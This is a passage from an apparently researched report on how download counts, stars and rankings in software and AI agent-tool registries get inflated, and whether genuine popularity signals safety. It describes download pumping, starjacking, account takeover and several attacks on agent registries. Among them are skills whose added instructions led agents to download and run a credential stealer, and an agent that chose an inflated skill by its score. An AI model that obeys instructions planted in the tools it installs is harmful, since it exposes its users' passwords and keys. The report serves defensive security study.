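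If most of those attackers had inflated their counts into the millions, their share would probably be much larger. But 1% of a very large total could still include inflated counts for some packages. Databricks also recorded downloads only when it scanned each package, so it would have missed any later inflation. Franco may be right that few publishers cheat, but even a few inflated packages make a high count on an unfamiliar package a weak trust signal.

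### A malicious package with 4.5 million downloads

In April 2025, the security company Safety found a malicious npm package called express-exp. Safety's *Russian Hackers Manipulate npm to Make Realistic Packages* (2025) explains that installing it on a Windows computer started a chain of downloads that ended with a program that stole web browser data. The package was ten days old and had only one version. npm showed 451,019 downloads for its first day and 4,531,209 for the following week.

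The same publisher had nine other packages with the same malicious code, none with an inflated count. The most popular of these was downloaded 142 times in a week. Perhaps hardly anyone installed it, since Tenable later measured a similar number for a single version of a test package with no users.

Paul McCarty, Safety's head of research, suspected but did not confirm that the attackers had sent their requests through residential proxies, which make traffic seem to come from many ordinary homes. Tenable's test suggests that they may not have needed proxies. Downloads averaged about 18,800 an hour on the first day, only slightly more than Tenable's laptop achieved, and about 27,000 an hour over the following week, so two such laptops could have produced them all.

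Attackers have inflated download counts on NuGet, a registry for Microsoft's .NET platform. In October 2025, one attacker published an imitation of Nethereum, a library for working with the Ethereum cryptocurrency network. Its name replaced only the last "e" with a Cyrillic letter that looks the same. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the package showed 11.7 million downloads, although NuGet removed it after four days.

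The security company ReversingLabs later found a set of tools for attacks of this kind, after its makers accidentally published part of it on NuGet. One tool, the "cloner", published several versions of a package in quick succession, which made it look actively maintained. Another, the "botter", inflated the download counts to make the package look widely used.

### Download pumping

Download pumping means raising a package's download count by publishing many versions of it. It works because other people's mirrors, analysis bots and security scanners download each new version as it appears. While monitoring new npm packages, Tenable's researchers noticed that some had unusually high download counts within hours of their first upload. These packages also had many versions.

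To measure the effect, Tenable created three test packages and published many versions of each. In the first package, only the version number changed. The second also had a postinstall script, a set of commands that npm runs automatically after installing a package. In the third, this script changed with every version.

| Test package | Average downloads per version |
|---|---|
| Only the version number changed | 135.55 |
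| Same postinstall script in every version | 141.91 |
| Postinstall script changed in every version | 158.16 |

The first result is the most important because it shows that a publisher can gain over 130 downloads by releasing a new version with only the version number changed. Eight such versions would give a package more than 1,000 downloads, so a package with no users would pass if an agent applied the 1,000-install minimum from find-skills to npm downloads.

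Tenable expected postinstall scripts to attract more scanners, because attackers often hide malicious commands in them. npm's public description of a package shows whether it has such a script, so scanners can prioritize those packages. The package with the changing script got about 17% more downloads per version than the plain one, but Tenable used only one package for each condition, so the difference may be due to chance. If the difference is real, suspicious features can make a package look more popular to developers by attracting scanners.

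Security companies can't easily avoid adding to the count, because they have to download a package to inspect its code, and npm counts that download like any other. They also have to act quickly, since a malicious version can do harm as soon as it is available. ReversingLabs quotes Waseem Ahmed of Secure.com, who describes this as "turning defenders' own scanners into an amplifier".

*Deriving a Usage-Independent Software Quality Metric* (2020) assumed that bot downloads were fairly stable and varied only with time, so that adjusting for the date would remove their effect. The adjustment works only if publishers release new versions at an ordinary rate, because a publisher who releases hundreds in a day receives far more bot downloads than others do on the same date.

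Tenable first saw attackers deliberately use download pumping in February 2026, with an npm package called ambar-src. In two hours, the attackers uploaded 428 harmless versions containing helper code for mathematics, text and time. Three days later, when the package had more than 30,000 downloads, they added a version with malware for Windows, Linux and macOS. They published 724 versions in total, and the package reached about 50,000 downloads.

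The versions also gave the package a long release history, so it looked actively maintained. A developer who checked both the download count and the history would have found two reassuring signs, but both came from the same uploads. Reading the code during the first three days would not have helped either, because it contained nothing malicious yet.

The count misled experts too. In its first report on the package, Tenable wrote that npm users had started downloading it right away. Three months later, the company attributed the high count to automated traffic. Tenable doesn't say how many people installed the malicious version, but the number could be far lower than 50,000.

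These figures come to about 70 downloads per version, roughly half the rate in Tenable's tests. Tenable doesn't explain the difference. Some robots may fetch only the newest version each time they check, so they would have missed versions that the attackers replaced within seconds. If so, publishing more slowly would have given the attackers more downloads per version.

Tenable tested download pumping only on npm, but argues that it could also work on PyPI, RubyGems and NuGet, where mirrors and scanners fetch new versions automatically too. Excluding known mirrors from PyPI's download counts would remove part of the effect, but scanners that use pip or another ordinary installer would still count as users.

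### Packages that nobody meant to promote

A publisher can produce the same effect unintentionally. From December 2025 to January 2026, four accounts used npm to store files, probably videos. Endor Labs, another security company, counted 101 packages with thousands of versions each. The packages contained large files labeled as web fonts but holding compressed or encrypted data. A few versions also included a playlist, and one playlist listed 1,247 six-second segments, or about two hours in total.

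The packages contained hardly any code, and none of it was malicious. npm still showed hundreds of thousands of downloads for some of them. The accounts uploaded 34 tebibytes of data, and Endor Labs estimates that npm sent out 4.3 pebibytes in one month. npm no longer lists the packages, and the four accounts were gone by 23 January.

Mirrors and scanners could account for nearly all of the 4.3 pebibytes of download traffic. That total is only about 130 times the amount uploaded, close to the 135.55 downloads per version that Tenable measured for a package with no users. Few people may have watched the videos, although Endor Labs suggests that the publishers were using npm to distribute the files on a large scale.

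### Which inflation leaves traces

Download pumping is the easier method to recognise, because it needs many versions and npm lists them all. Very few legitimate projects publish 428 versions in two hours. An attacker could publish five versions a day for a month. This would look less strange, since some legitimate projects release an automatic build every day, and at the rate in Tenable's tests it would still add about 20,000 downloads.

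Dividing downloads by the number of versions exposes both the fast and the slow form. If the result is around 150 or less, mirrors and scanners could explain the whole count, so it is no evidence that anybody uses the package. The result for ambar-src was about 70. A low result does not prove that the publisher cheated, because little-used packages from honest publishers often have one too.

The check doesn't work against repeated requests, which can raise a single version's count without limit. The timing of downloads can still look suspicious, as it did when the previously unknown package express-exp gained 451,019 on its first day. Anyone could have noticed this, because npm makes daily counts public. Careless attackers can also leave evidence in the counts of different versions. In a campaign of 14 malicious NuGet packages, ReversingLabs found one whose older versions had inflated counts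 while the newest still showed its true count.

Another possible sign of inflation is a lack of dependents, which are other packages that need this one to work. A code library with millions of downloads would normally have some. Swierzy and colleagues recommend looking for such mismatches between metrics, since cheats usually inflate only the number they care about. But mismatches are also common among packages whose numbers haven't been inflated. *On the Diversity of Software Package Popularity Metrics* (2019) found that most popularity metrics for npm packages did not correlate strongly with one another.

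For agent tools, a lack of dependents is an even weaker warning sign. People usually run an MCP server directly rather than build other software on it, so a widely used one may have no dependents.

Dependent counts can also be faked. Swierzy and colleagues investigated tea, a scheme that promised rewards to open-source projects that many other packages depended on. They identified 71,710 sham npm packages, about 2% of all those on the public list, apparently created to collect these rewards. Of the 1,000 npm packages with the most direct dependents, 532 were shams.

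In this case, some of the projects had thousands of dependents but fewer than ten downloads a week, because the scheme rewarded dependents and not downloads. But when the researchers counted indirect dependents, meaning packages that need a package through one or more others, none of the top 1,000 was a sham.

Gradual inflation is the hardest to detect. Swierzy and colleagues consider the history of a metric harder to fake than its current value. An attacker can't add downloads to past months, and so has to start well before the attack. But a patient attacker can send a modest number of requests every day, without a burst of versions or a sudden jump in downloads. npm's public figures don't show where requests came from, and in PyPI's records, requests made through an ordinary installer look the same as those of real users. To an outsider, the result could look just like package A in the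 example, where one developer's builds produce 600 downloads a week.

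## How registries rank tools, and two attacks on ClawHub's counter

Faking a download count makes a tool look more trustworthy, and it can usually also move the tool to a position where more people and agents will see it.

### From a count to a position

The simplest ranking sorts a list by one number. On ClawHub, OpenClaw's registry, programs can request skills sorted by downloads, stars, current installs or all-time installs. If a program doesn't choose an order, ClawHub lists the most recently updated skills first, according to OpenClaw's *HTTP API* documentation from May 2026. A publisher can return to the top of that list at any time by releasing a new version.

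A trending page ranks tools by recent activity, which on ClawHub means installs in the last seven days. Suppose an established skill has 50,000 installs in total and gains 300 a week. An attacker with a new skill would need more than 50,000 fake installs to overtake it on the all-time list, but only 301 in one week to overtake it on the trending page.

Search rankings also depend on how well each tool matches the query. ClawHub's search score combines how close the skill's text is in meaning to the query, a bonus if words in the query exactly match the skill's name, and a small bonus for downloads. The download bonus is logarithmic, so going from 10 downloads to 1,000 helps about as much as going from 1,000 to 100,000. This keeps the most popular skills from dominating every search, but it also means that an attacker gains the most from the first few thousand fake downloads.

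OpenClaw says relevance outweighs popularity, and a skill whose name exactly matches the search can rank above one with many more downloads. Zhang's *How I Got 12 Number One Rankings on ClawHub in 5 Days* supports this. Zhang reports publishing 13 video-editing skills in March 2026, of which only two appeared in search results at first. Zhang then changed the names and descriptions but not the code, and by the fifth day twelve of the skills ranked first for their target search terms. An attacker could do the same without faking any downloads.

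A registry can also combine many measurements into one score. Glama's *20 Best GitHub MCP Servers, Compared (September 2026)* (2026), a ranking that the MCP registry Glama rebuilds every week, uses this formula:

score = (0.40 × adoption + 0.24 × maintenance + 0.14 × momentum + 0.13 × tool quality + 0.09 × trust) × relevance × continuity × evidence

The five measurements in brackets run from 0 to 100. The three multipliers, which can only lower the result, reflect how directly the server is about the topic, whether its developers still update it, and how much independent evidence of adoption it has. GitHub's official server came first with 92.7. Another server had a weighted mean of 85.6, but its relevance multiplier of 0.78 reduced its score to 66.8.

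Adoption and momentum make up 54% of the weighted mean, and both are based on popularity, measured by stars, npm downloads and use through Glama. "Trust" makes up 9%. It reflects the server's licence and whether the publisher is the company whose service the server connects to, so it doesn't measure whether the code is safe. The second-place server had a trust score of 0 because of its licence. The fifth-place server had 12 stars and no changes for 169 days, and it expects a token with administrator rights over the user's GitHub organization.

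Glama's star scores fit the formula 25 × log₁₀(1 + stars), capped at 100. A server with 12 stars gets 28 points, and one with 2,634 gets 86. Buying 100 stars for $10 would raise the first server's star score to 51. For a server with no npm package and no recent use through Glama, adoption depends on stars alone, so this purchase would add about nine points to the weighted mean, not counting any gain in momentum. Fewer than ten points separated ninth place from twentieth in the September ranking.

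The multipliers do limit the effect of stars. The ranking's most-starred server, with 89,977 stars, came only seventeenth, partly because nobody had changed it for 404 days. But the multipliers protect users from neglected tools more than from malicious ones, since an attacker can easily keep a repository active.

### What the main registries show

The official MCP Registry doesn't rank servers by popularity. Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry* describes the registry's contents as "deliberately unopinionated" and leaves ratings and curation to the marketplaces that copy them. The registry's working group also lists choosing between servers for users as out of scope (Model Context Protocol).

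GitHub (2025) launched its own MCP registry on 16 September 2025. It offered one-click installation in the code editor VS Code and sorted servers by stars and community activity, which GitHub advertised as "signal over noise". GitHub also planned to automatically add servers that developers published in the official registry. The official registry avoids ranking servers, but GitHub's would rank them by stars.

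Smithery, which lists and hosts MCP servers, shows how many times clients have connected to each one and whether Smithery has verified it (Smithery's *List all servers*). In April 2026, the first ten servers in its default listing were all verified but not ranked by number of connections. Brave Search was third with 12,352 connections, and Google Sheets was fifth with 50,498 (Smithery).

The directory PulseMCP estimates each server's weekly downloads, and in June 2025 its users could sort servers by popularity over a week, a month or all time. Glama's front page lists the most-starred of its 82,574 servers first (*Every MCP server, in one registry*). In February 2026, Glama added an option to sort by use over the last 30 days (*Popular MCP Servers*, 2026).

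The table compares the seven registries. The entries for GitHub and PulseMCP rely partly on information from 2025, so their sorting options may have changed.

| Registry | Popularity numbers | Ways of ordering tools | Other signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official MCP Registry | None | No ranking | Publisher controls the account or domain in the name |
| GitHub | Stars | Stars and community activity | Provider's name |
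| Smithery | Connections | Relevance in search; a default order that doesn't strictly follow use | Verified mark |
| Glama | Stars, npm downloads, use through Glama | Combined score, stars, 30-day use | Grades for security, licence and quality |
| PulseMCP | Estimated weekly downloads | Recommended, newest, popularity over three periods | Labels such as "official" |
| skills.sh | Installs | Installs, trending | Results of partners' security audits |
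| ClawHub | Downloads, stars, current and all-time installs | Search score, last update, any of the popularity numbers, trending | Security scan results |

GitHub and Glama both use GitHub stars, so one purchase of fake stars can improve a server's position on both. The numbers on Smithery, skills.sh and ClawHub come from their own systems, so an attacker has to fake each one separately. Vercel's *Building a self-driving skills.sh leaderboard* reports attempts to inflate install counts within days of skills.sh's launch, although the site counts repeated installs by the same user only once an hour (skills.sh's *Privacy*).

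A skill can look popular by its download count and almost unused by its install count, even on the same page. ClawHub's page for a skill that fetches rankings from skills.sh showed 937 downloads but only 3 all-time installs (*Trending Skills*). Its page for a skill that looks up ClawHub statistics showed 396 downloads and 1 install (Jeff, *Clawhub Skills Stats*). The counts probably differ because some users don't send install reports and many downloads are automated. A list sorted by downloads could therefore rank a skill with almost no confirmed users above one with many.

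### How a high position brings more installs

Ranking by installs can turn a small lead into a large one. In an invented example, two equally good skills have 110 and 100 installs. Every week, 60 people install the one listed first and 20 install the other. After ten weeks, the first skill has 710 installs and the second has 300.

Now suppose the publisher of the second skill adds 11 fake installs at the start. That skill takes first place with 111, and after ten weeks it has 711 installs while its rival has 310. Only about 1.5% of its installs are fake, so a test for a high proportion of fakes would probably miss them. If the registry finds and removes all 11, the skill still leads by 700 to 310. An attacker may therefore need to cheat only briefly, and correcting the count later doesn't undo the effect.

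Agents can spread a ranking further. The Trending Skills tool shows the skills.sh rankings to users of another registry. A different skill on ClawHub gives agents lists of the most downloaded and most starred skills. It also has a "security-certified" list of every skill that ClawHub hasn't flagged as suspicious or blocked as malware. An agent that asks for certified skills will see the most downloaded ones first, even though certification means only that a scan found nothing.

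### The first attack: counting every repeat

In January 2026, Jamieson O'Reilly, founder of the security company Dvuln, tested whether a fake download count could help a malicious skill spread. OpenClaw was then changing its name from Clawdbot to Moltbot, and its registry was called ClawdHub. O'Reilly published a skill named "What Would Elon Do", which promised to help people make decisions the way Elon Musk does. When someone used it, it displayed a harmless message saying they had been hacked (404 Media's *Silicon Valley’s Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws*).

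The registry counted every download request. It did not limit the number of requests or check whether they came from the same person, so O'Reilly could raise the count to more than 4,000 by repeating one request. Richardson had exploited the same weakness on npm five years earlier. The Stack reports that 4,000 downloads were enough to take the skill to the top of the download chart on a registry only a few months old. O'Reilly also told the publication that the site's design encouraged users to sort by popularity.

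Developers in seven countries then downloaded the skill before O'Reilly ended the experiment. Some accounts say there were 16 of them, but neither The Stack nor 404 Media, which both interviewed O'Reilly, gives that figure. Sixteen developers would be few compared with the 4,000 fake downloads, but could be enough for an attacker, because an OpenClaw agent often has access to its user's email, files and passwords.

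### The second attack: going around the checks

By March, ClawHub had limited how many requests each user or network address could send through its ordinary download path, and it counted at most one download of a given skill per hour from each. One address could therefore add no more than 24 downloads a day to a skill, and would need more than five months to add 4,000.

The security company Silverfort found a way around these checks by reading ClawHub's public source code. Silverfort's *Hijacking trust* describes a second function that increased the download count directly. The developers had apparently meant it for internal use but declared it public by mistake. Anyone on the internet could call it as often as they liked, without logging in or downloading anything.

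Silverfort published a skill that let an OpenClaw agent manage email and meetings in Outlook. Its script also sent Silverfort the user's name and the computer's network name, using code that looked like ordinary usage reporting. No check identified the skill as malicious. The researchers then used the flaw to request more than 20,000 downloads, and within minutes the skill rose to first place in its category.

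Over six days, Silverfort's server recorded about 3,900 executions of the skill, including some at public companies, from more than 50 cities. Silverfort reported the flaw on 16 March 2026, and OpenClaw's developers fixed it within 24 hours.

Silverfort says more downloads put a skill higher in ClawHub's search results. OpenClaw's documentation from May gives downloads a much smaller role, as a minor bonus and a way to break ties. The developers may have reduced the weight of downloads after the attack. Or the bonus may always have been small, but large enough to decide between several Outlook skills that matched a search about equally well.

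### Did the fake downloads bring in the users?

Both attacks show that an outsider could set ClawHub's download count at will, and that code from an unknown publisher then ran on other people's computers. The evidence that the fake count caused people to install the skills is weaker. Neither O'Reilly nor Silverfort published a similar skill without fake downloads, so nobody knows how many users the test skills would have attracted anyway. Some people may have installed them regardless, because a skill for Outlook is useful to many people and ClawHub was growing quickly.

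Inflating the download count may have helped attract users. The two ClawHub skills with 1 and 3 recorded installs suggest that an obscure skill can stay almost unused, though both were also useful to fewer people than an Outlook skill. Silverfort assumed that nobody would want a skill with zero downloads, but did not report how many people used its own skill before the count went up.

If the inflation did help, people may have trusted the high number, or they may have picked the top result without looking at the number. Hiding download counts would prevent the first effect but not the second. A better test would publish several similar skills, inflate the counts of a random half, and compare real installs. The field experiments by Shen and colleagues, which did have a comparison group, found no detectable effect from modest inflation.

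The 3,900 figure counts executions rather than users. The skill contacted Silverfort's server each time it ran, and an agent that manages a calendar might run it many times a day. At ten runs a day, 65 users would produce 3,900 executions in six days. The 50 cities suggest at least 50 or so users, although network addresses don't always show where a person is, and security researchers testing the skill would add locations too. The number of users could be anywhere from a few dozen to a few thousand. Silverfort collected usernames and network names, so it could have counted distinct users, but it published only the number of executions. Its statement that attackers could run code on "thousands of machines" is plausible for a longer attack, but the test does not demonstrate it.

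### The agent's choice

Silverfort also asked an OpenClaw agent to choose a skill for managing email and calendar tasks. The agent searched ClawHub and picked the test skill, explaining that it had the highest score.

The agent chose between skills using each one's name, summary and search score. The score combined relevance with download count, but the agent could not see how much each contributed. Even if a user told the agent to ignore download counts and it obeyed, a fake count would still affect its choice through the score. A registry could avoid this by giving agents the relevance and download parts separately.

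Silverfort reports a single choice by the agent and doesn't say what it chose before the count was inflated. The test skill's description also fitted the request well, so the agent might have picked it anyway. Models also don't always explain their choices accurately. Controlled experiments on how agents respond to popularity provide better evidence.

### Malicious skills among the most downloaded

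Attackers were using ClawHub within days of O'Reilly's test. OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Target OpenClaw Users* (2026) attributes 386 malicious skills to seven accounts, and 354 of them to one account, hightower6eu. Most appeared between 31 January and 2 February. The attackers presented many of the skills as tools for automating cryptocurrency trading, and told users that they required another program, which was malware that stole passwords and cryptocurrency wallet keys.

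The skills from hightower6eu had almost 7,000 downloads in total, and some were among the most downloaded on ClawHub. The average was only about 20 per skill, but downloads varied widely. The account had published many near-identical copies under slightly different names. More than 30 copies that used ClawHub's name had over 3,000 downloads in total, or up to about 100 each, while more than 60 copies of a YouTube skill had just over 400, or about 7 each. Publishing so many copies may have helped the attacker fill the search results, so that a user who rejected one copy might have picked another.

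OpenSourceMalware doesn't establish whether the downloads were genuine. The attacker could have inflated them if the flaw that O'Reilly had just publicised was still open, and scanners could have downloaded some of the rest automatically. Even a genuine download did not necessarily lead to an infection, because the user still had to follow the instructions and install the extra program. But anyone who sorted ClawHub by downloads that week to find safe skills would have seen malware near the top.

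## What a genuine star count says about a tool's safety

Most publishers probably never buy a star or script a download, so their counts reflect real interest. Several research teams have compared popularity with security problems across thousands of MCP servers and skills, and most found little difference between popular tools and obscure ones. There are reasons to expect popular tools to be safer, since more people might notice a flaw and report it, and a project with many users has more to lose by ignoring one. But popular tools also tend to have more features, and so more code in which to make mistakes.

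### A census of the MCP Registry

Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, examined the whole official MCP Registry as of August 2026, when it listed 21,643 servers. Kraishan obtained source code from GitHub for 14,353 of them and scanned up to 40 files in each repository for 31 text patterns that suggest a weakness. The scanner flagged at least one high-severity weakness in 1,599 of these servers (11.1%). The most common by far was unauthenticated network exposure, for example code that turns off authentication, so that anyone who can reach the server can use it.

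Kraishan checked 294 of the scanner's findings by hand and judged 165 to be real, a precision of 0.56. The scanner did well on simple patterns but badly where a weakness depends on how the program uses a value. It was correct in 39 of 42 reports that a server relied on a package without specifying an exact version, but in only 7 of 42 reports of command injection, where a user's input can end up running as a system command. After adjusting for these errors, Kraishan estimates that about 7.6% of servers have a real high-severity weakness.

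Nearly all the weaknesses the scanner checks for are mistakes that an honest developer could make. The exception is tool poisoning, in which a tool's description contains hidden instructions to the model, and the scanner found no cases of it. So the census can show whether popular servers are better built, but not whether they are less likely to steal from their users.

Stars were almost unrelated to the number of findings. The rank correlation between the two was 0.008, where −1 would mean that more stars always went with fewer findings and 0 would mean no consistent trend.

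Kraishan also divided the servers into deciles by star count. The share with a high-severity finding was highest in the second decile, at 18.6%. It fell in the middle deciles, rose again in the eighth and ninth, and was lowest in the tenth, at 7.5%. Kraishan suggests that servers in the second decile may have been visible enough to attract use but not scrutiny.

This explanation is doubtful. About half of the servers have no stars, so the first and second deciles should both consist entirely of such servers, yet the rate in the first decile works out to only about 10.7%. Something other than popularity must explain the gap between the two deciles, perhaps the order in which the data listed servers with equal stars. The contrast between the top tenth, at 7.5%, and all the other servers, at about 11.5%, is more meaningful.

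### What an odds ratio of 0.78 means

To separate popularity from other features, Kraishan fitted a logistic regression. This model predicts the odds of a high-severity finding, meaning the chance of having one divided by the chance of having none:

log(odds) = β₀ + β₁ log(1 + stars) + β₂ log(1 + files) + β₃ log(1 + age) + …

The remaining terms cover whether the repository has recent updates, whether its owner has archived it, and whether it has a licence. The odds ratio for stars is 0.78, so the odds fall by 22% with each increase of 1 in log(1 + stars). With natural logarithms, that increase means about 2.7 times as many stars.

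Going from 10 stars to 1,000 raises log(1 + stars) by log(1,001/11), which is 4.51. This multiplies the odds by

0.78^4.51 ≈ 0.33

The odds ratio has a 95% interval of 0.75 to 0.82. For two servers of the same size and age, this means the odds of a high-severity finding at 1,000 stars are between 0.27 and 0.41 times the odds at 10 stars. If the server with 10 stars has an 11% chance of such a finding, the server with 1,000 stars has a chance of about 4%.

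That sizeable difference is compatible with a correlation of practically zero because popular servers also tend to be larger, and larger servers have more findings. In the same model, each increase of 1 in log(1 + files) multiplies the odds by 1.94, and each increase of 1 in log(1 + age) multiplies them by 1.38. A server with 1,000 stars and 32 files therefore has about the same odds as a server of the same age with 10 stars and 5 files. The advantage also nearly disappears if the popular server is three times as old and has three times as many files.

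The rank correlation is also an insensitive measure. About 85% of servers have no findings and half have no stars, so many servers are tied, and a difference confined to the top tenth barely changes the correlation.

Of two servers of similar size and age, the more popular one is somewhat less likely to have a weakness. The raw figures, which don't adjust for size, better describe the choice of a user who picks the first server on a list sorted by stars, because that server may also differ from the others in size.

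Even the like-for-like advantage may be smaller than it looks. The scanner read at most 40 files per repository, so it probably missed more weaknesses in the largest projects, many of which are popular. All the variables together also predict very little. The model's pseudo-R², which would be 1 for perfect prediction, is 0.05. The result applies to stars that come with real users and developers, and buying fake stars does not remove any weaknesses.

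### Other scans of servers and skills

TrendAI's *Stars Don't Save You*, by researchers at the security company Trend Micro, reaches a similar conclusion from different data. The researchers collected information on 9,695 MCP servers between November 2025 and March 2026 and matched it with an earlier automated code analysis, which had found security issues in 5,832 of the servers. They excluded 3,573 whose only issue was a lack of authentication, which left 2,259 servers with 4,982 issues. Most of Kraishan's high-severity findings are unauthenticated exposure, so the two studies largely count different problems.

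TrendAI grouped the servers into four tiers by star count: 0, 1 to 9, 10 to 49, and 50 or more. The average number of issues per server hardly changed across tiers. Servers with a directory's verification badge also had about as many issues as those without one. However, the top tier includes both servers with 60 stars and servers with 80,000, so its average could hide a lower issue count among the most popular servers.

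*Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026) examines a flaw in which an MCP server checks a user's permission once and then accepts later requests without checking who sent them. Another agent that can reach the server can then act with the first user's access. Among servers with up to 50 stars, 48.1% were free of this flaw, compared with 34.8% of those with more than 1,000 stars. The second group contains only 66 servers, so the gap may be partly chance, but it doesn't support the idea that popular servers are safer.

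*Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) used the results of the security scanners on skills.sh. At least one scanner had flagged 19.3% of the 62,219 skills. The rate was 21.4% for skills in repositories with more than 1,000 stars and 16.2% for skills with more than 1,000 installs.

The table compares these results using the likelihood ratio introduced earlier, calculated here as the share of unflagged tools that have the popularity signal divided by the share of flagged tools that have it.

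| Study | Popularity signal | Flagged, among tools with the signal | Flagged, among all tools | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kraishan | Top tenth by stars | 7.5% | 11.1% | 1.5 |
| Holzbauer and colleagues | More than 1,000 installs | 16.2% | 19.3% | 1.2 |
| Holzbauer and colleagues | Repository with more than 1,000 stars | 21.4% | 19.3% | 0.9 |
| *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* | More than 1,000 stars | 65.2% | 52.7% | 0.6 |

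The highest ratio here, 1.5, is much closer to 1 (no information) than to the 10 in the invented registry where no attacker bought stars. The true ratio may be further from 1, because false alarms that are equally common at every level of popularity pull the measured ratio towards 1.

False alarms are common among skills. Holzbauer and colleagues compared 2,887 flagged cases with the projects around them to see whether the suspicious behaviour made sense there. A skill for managing servers, for instance, has a good reason to run system commands. Only 15 cases (0.52%) still looked suspicious. The 19.3% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how many skills are dangerous. None of these studies compares the popularity of confirmed malicious tools with that of safe ones.

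### More users behind each flaw

A flaw in a popular server can harm more people, as TrendAI illustrates with a server that has 80,000 stars and a moderate number of issues. TrendAI also found a server with over 100 stars whose tools passed input straight to Python's eval() function, which runs whatever code it receives.

A popular tool can expose more people to a weakness even if it is less likely to have one. In the earlier example, the server with 1,000 stars has a 4% chance of a high-severity finding, compared with 11% for the server with 10 stars. If the number of users rises in proportion to stars, the more popular server has 100 times as many users, so the expected number of people exposed to a weakness is about 35 times as high.

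Reach affects even someone choosing a server for personal use, who may care only about the 4%. An attacker gains more from a flaw in a widely used server and so has more reason to look for one. Honest researchers also have more reason to look, and none of these studies measured which group usually finds flaws first. A company that approves one server for all its staff, or a registry that decides which servers to inspect, has to consider reach as well as the chance of a flaw.

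### Stars that belong to another project

A real star count can also appear beside the wrong tool. Publishers usually name a source repository in a package's metadata, and some registries show that repository's stars on the package page. If the registry doesn't check the link, a publisher can name anyone's repository. The security company Checkmarx called this starjacking.

Checkmarx's *StarJacking* describes a PyPI package called pampyio. Its page matched that of pampy, a pattern-matching library with more than 600,000 downloads, except for the name and the install command. Pampyio's own code was harmless, but it required a second package, redapty, which sent the user's environment variables to a remote server. Programs often keep passwords and access keys in these variables. The two packages had over 70,000 downloads, though automated requests may account for many of them.

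A careful user who followed the link would have found pampy's repository and seen nothing wrong with it. Some honest publishers displayed another project's stars by accident. The template in PyPI's packaging tutorial already linked to a popular repository, and the instructions were to change only the package name.

To estimate how common starjacking might be, Checkmarx counted packages that shared a repository link with another package. These packages made up 3.03% of PyPI and 7.23% of npm. Many are probably legitimate, because one project can publish several packages from the same repository. The method also misses a package that shows the stars of an unrelated repository if no other package links to it.

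Checkmarx's *Falling Stars*, a later survey of 21 package registries, found that most don't show GitHub statistics. Yarn, which lists JavaScript packages, had removed them. npm still showed the number of issues and pull requests for an unverified repository, but not its stars. CPAN, the Perl registry, still showed unverified GitHub statistics.

Since August 2024, PyPI has shown a repository's stars on a package's page only if it has verified the package's link to that repository. For the link to be verified, the publisher has to upload the package through an automated workflow in the repository, which proves where the upload came from. PyPI's *Project Metadata* warns that PyPI checks the link only at upload. If the repository later changes hands, the page still shows the link as verified, along with the repository's current star count.

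Verification also doesn't prove that the package contains the code in the repository. In July 2026, an attacker created a repository with harmless-looking code for a package called paperclip-ai. According to Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain*, the repository's workflow ignored that code and sent PyPI a file the attacker had uploaded by hand, which contained a program that stole passwords and keys. The link would meet PyPI's test because the upload did come from the repository.

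The official MCP registry checks that a package belongs to the server that lists it. An npm package, for example, must contain the server's registered name (Model Context Protocol). But the publishing checks listed in Glama's *Official MCP Registry Server.json Requirements* (2026) don't cover the link to the source repository. If a marketplace copied that link without checking it and showed the repository's stars, starjacking would work there too.

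Starjacking in this form doesn't work on skills.sh, because its installer downloads each skill from the repository named in the listing. The stars may still have little to do with the skill, because all the skills in a repository share one star count. In the data from Holzbauer and colleagues, 528 repositories with more than 1,000 stars contained 7,725 skills, or about 15 each. Most of the stars may come from people who like the project's main software and have never used any of the skills.

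A stranger can also take over a skill. If a developer renames a GitHub account, someone else may be able to register the old name and create a repository at the old address. The directories skills.sh and SkillsDirectory would then send users to the new owner's files. Holzbauer and colleagues found seven repositories open to this attack, containing 121 skills in total. Half of the affected skills on skills.sh had 25 downloads or fewer, but one had 2,032. The new repository would start with no stars, but the skill would probably keep its download count on skills.sh because its address would be the same.

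The researchers registered the old account names to keep attackers from taking them. Because GitHub accounts have to be created by hand, they tested only repositories with at least five stars, so the real number of vulnerable skills is probably higher.

### Code that changes after people have starred it

Even without a takeover, the original owner can change the tool. A star applies to a repository, not to a particular version, so it remains when the code changes. An install count on skills.sh also carries over with every update.

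Changes are common in the MCP Registry. Of the 21,643 servers in Kraishan's census, 8,900 had published more than one version, and 51.1% of these had changed their description, their packages or the address of a remote server. In 40.6%, at least one change was silent, meaning the names stayed the same while the description or destination changed.

A server can count as changed in these figures without having become a different tool. The most common change, found in 36.4% of the servers, was a new description, and many of these edits may be trivial. At least half of the servers that changed did so on the day they first appeared, before many people could have starred them. But the registry keeps no record of what a server's tools do, so a server could change its behaviour completely without being counted as changed.

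In the most worrying change, 370 servers (4.2%) kept their names but moved their remote addresses to different hosts. A user who had connected one of them to an agent might then be sending data to another computer without any notice. Kraishan believes most had simply changed hosting providers, but neither the registry nor the user's software can distinguish a routine move from a takeover.

Servers with silent changes had 2.96 times the odds of a high-severity finding, whereas the odds differed by a factor of only about 1.5 between the top and bottom star deciles. But Kraishan did not adjust the 2.96 figure for size or age, and a server with many versions has had more opportunities to change. A hasty developer might also make frequent changes and introduce more weaknesses. Silent changes may therefore be a useful reason to inspect a server, though they don't show that anyone tampered with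 it.

Zenity Labs, the research group of a company that sells security for AI agents, found a deliberate case in the summer of 2026. On 2 July, an attacker copied the whole repository of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, including its skills, into a GitHub organisation with a similar name. By 5 July, skills.sh listed the copied skills, and one already had 2,264 installs, more than twice the minimum in the find-skills instructions. At that point, the copies were still identical to the originals.

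On 11 July, the attacker added a new installation guide to the skills, with instructions for the agent to download and run a program from the attacker's server. On a Mac, the program searched 127 locations for passwords, cloud credentials and access keys, then sent the attacker whatever it found. That day, the six skills ranked eighth on the skills.sh trending list, which showed 46,600 combined installs. By 2 August, the total was over 1.7 million. GitHub and Vercel, which runs skills.sh, removed the skills within 12 hours of hearing from Zenity.

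The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* says the attackers waited for downloads to pile up before adding the malicious instructions. But the skills were clean for only about six days after they first appeared on skills.sh, and most of the 1.7 million installs were probably recorded in the three weeks after the attackers changed the skills. The early installs helped the skills onto the trending list, where many more people and agents could find them.

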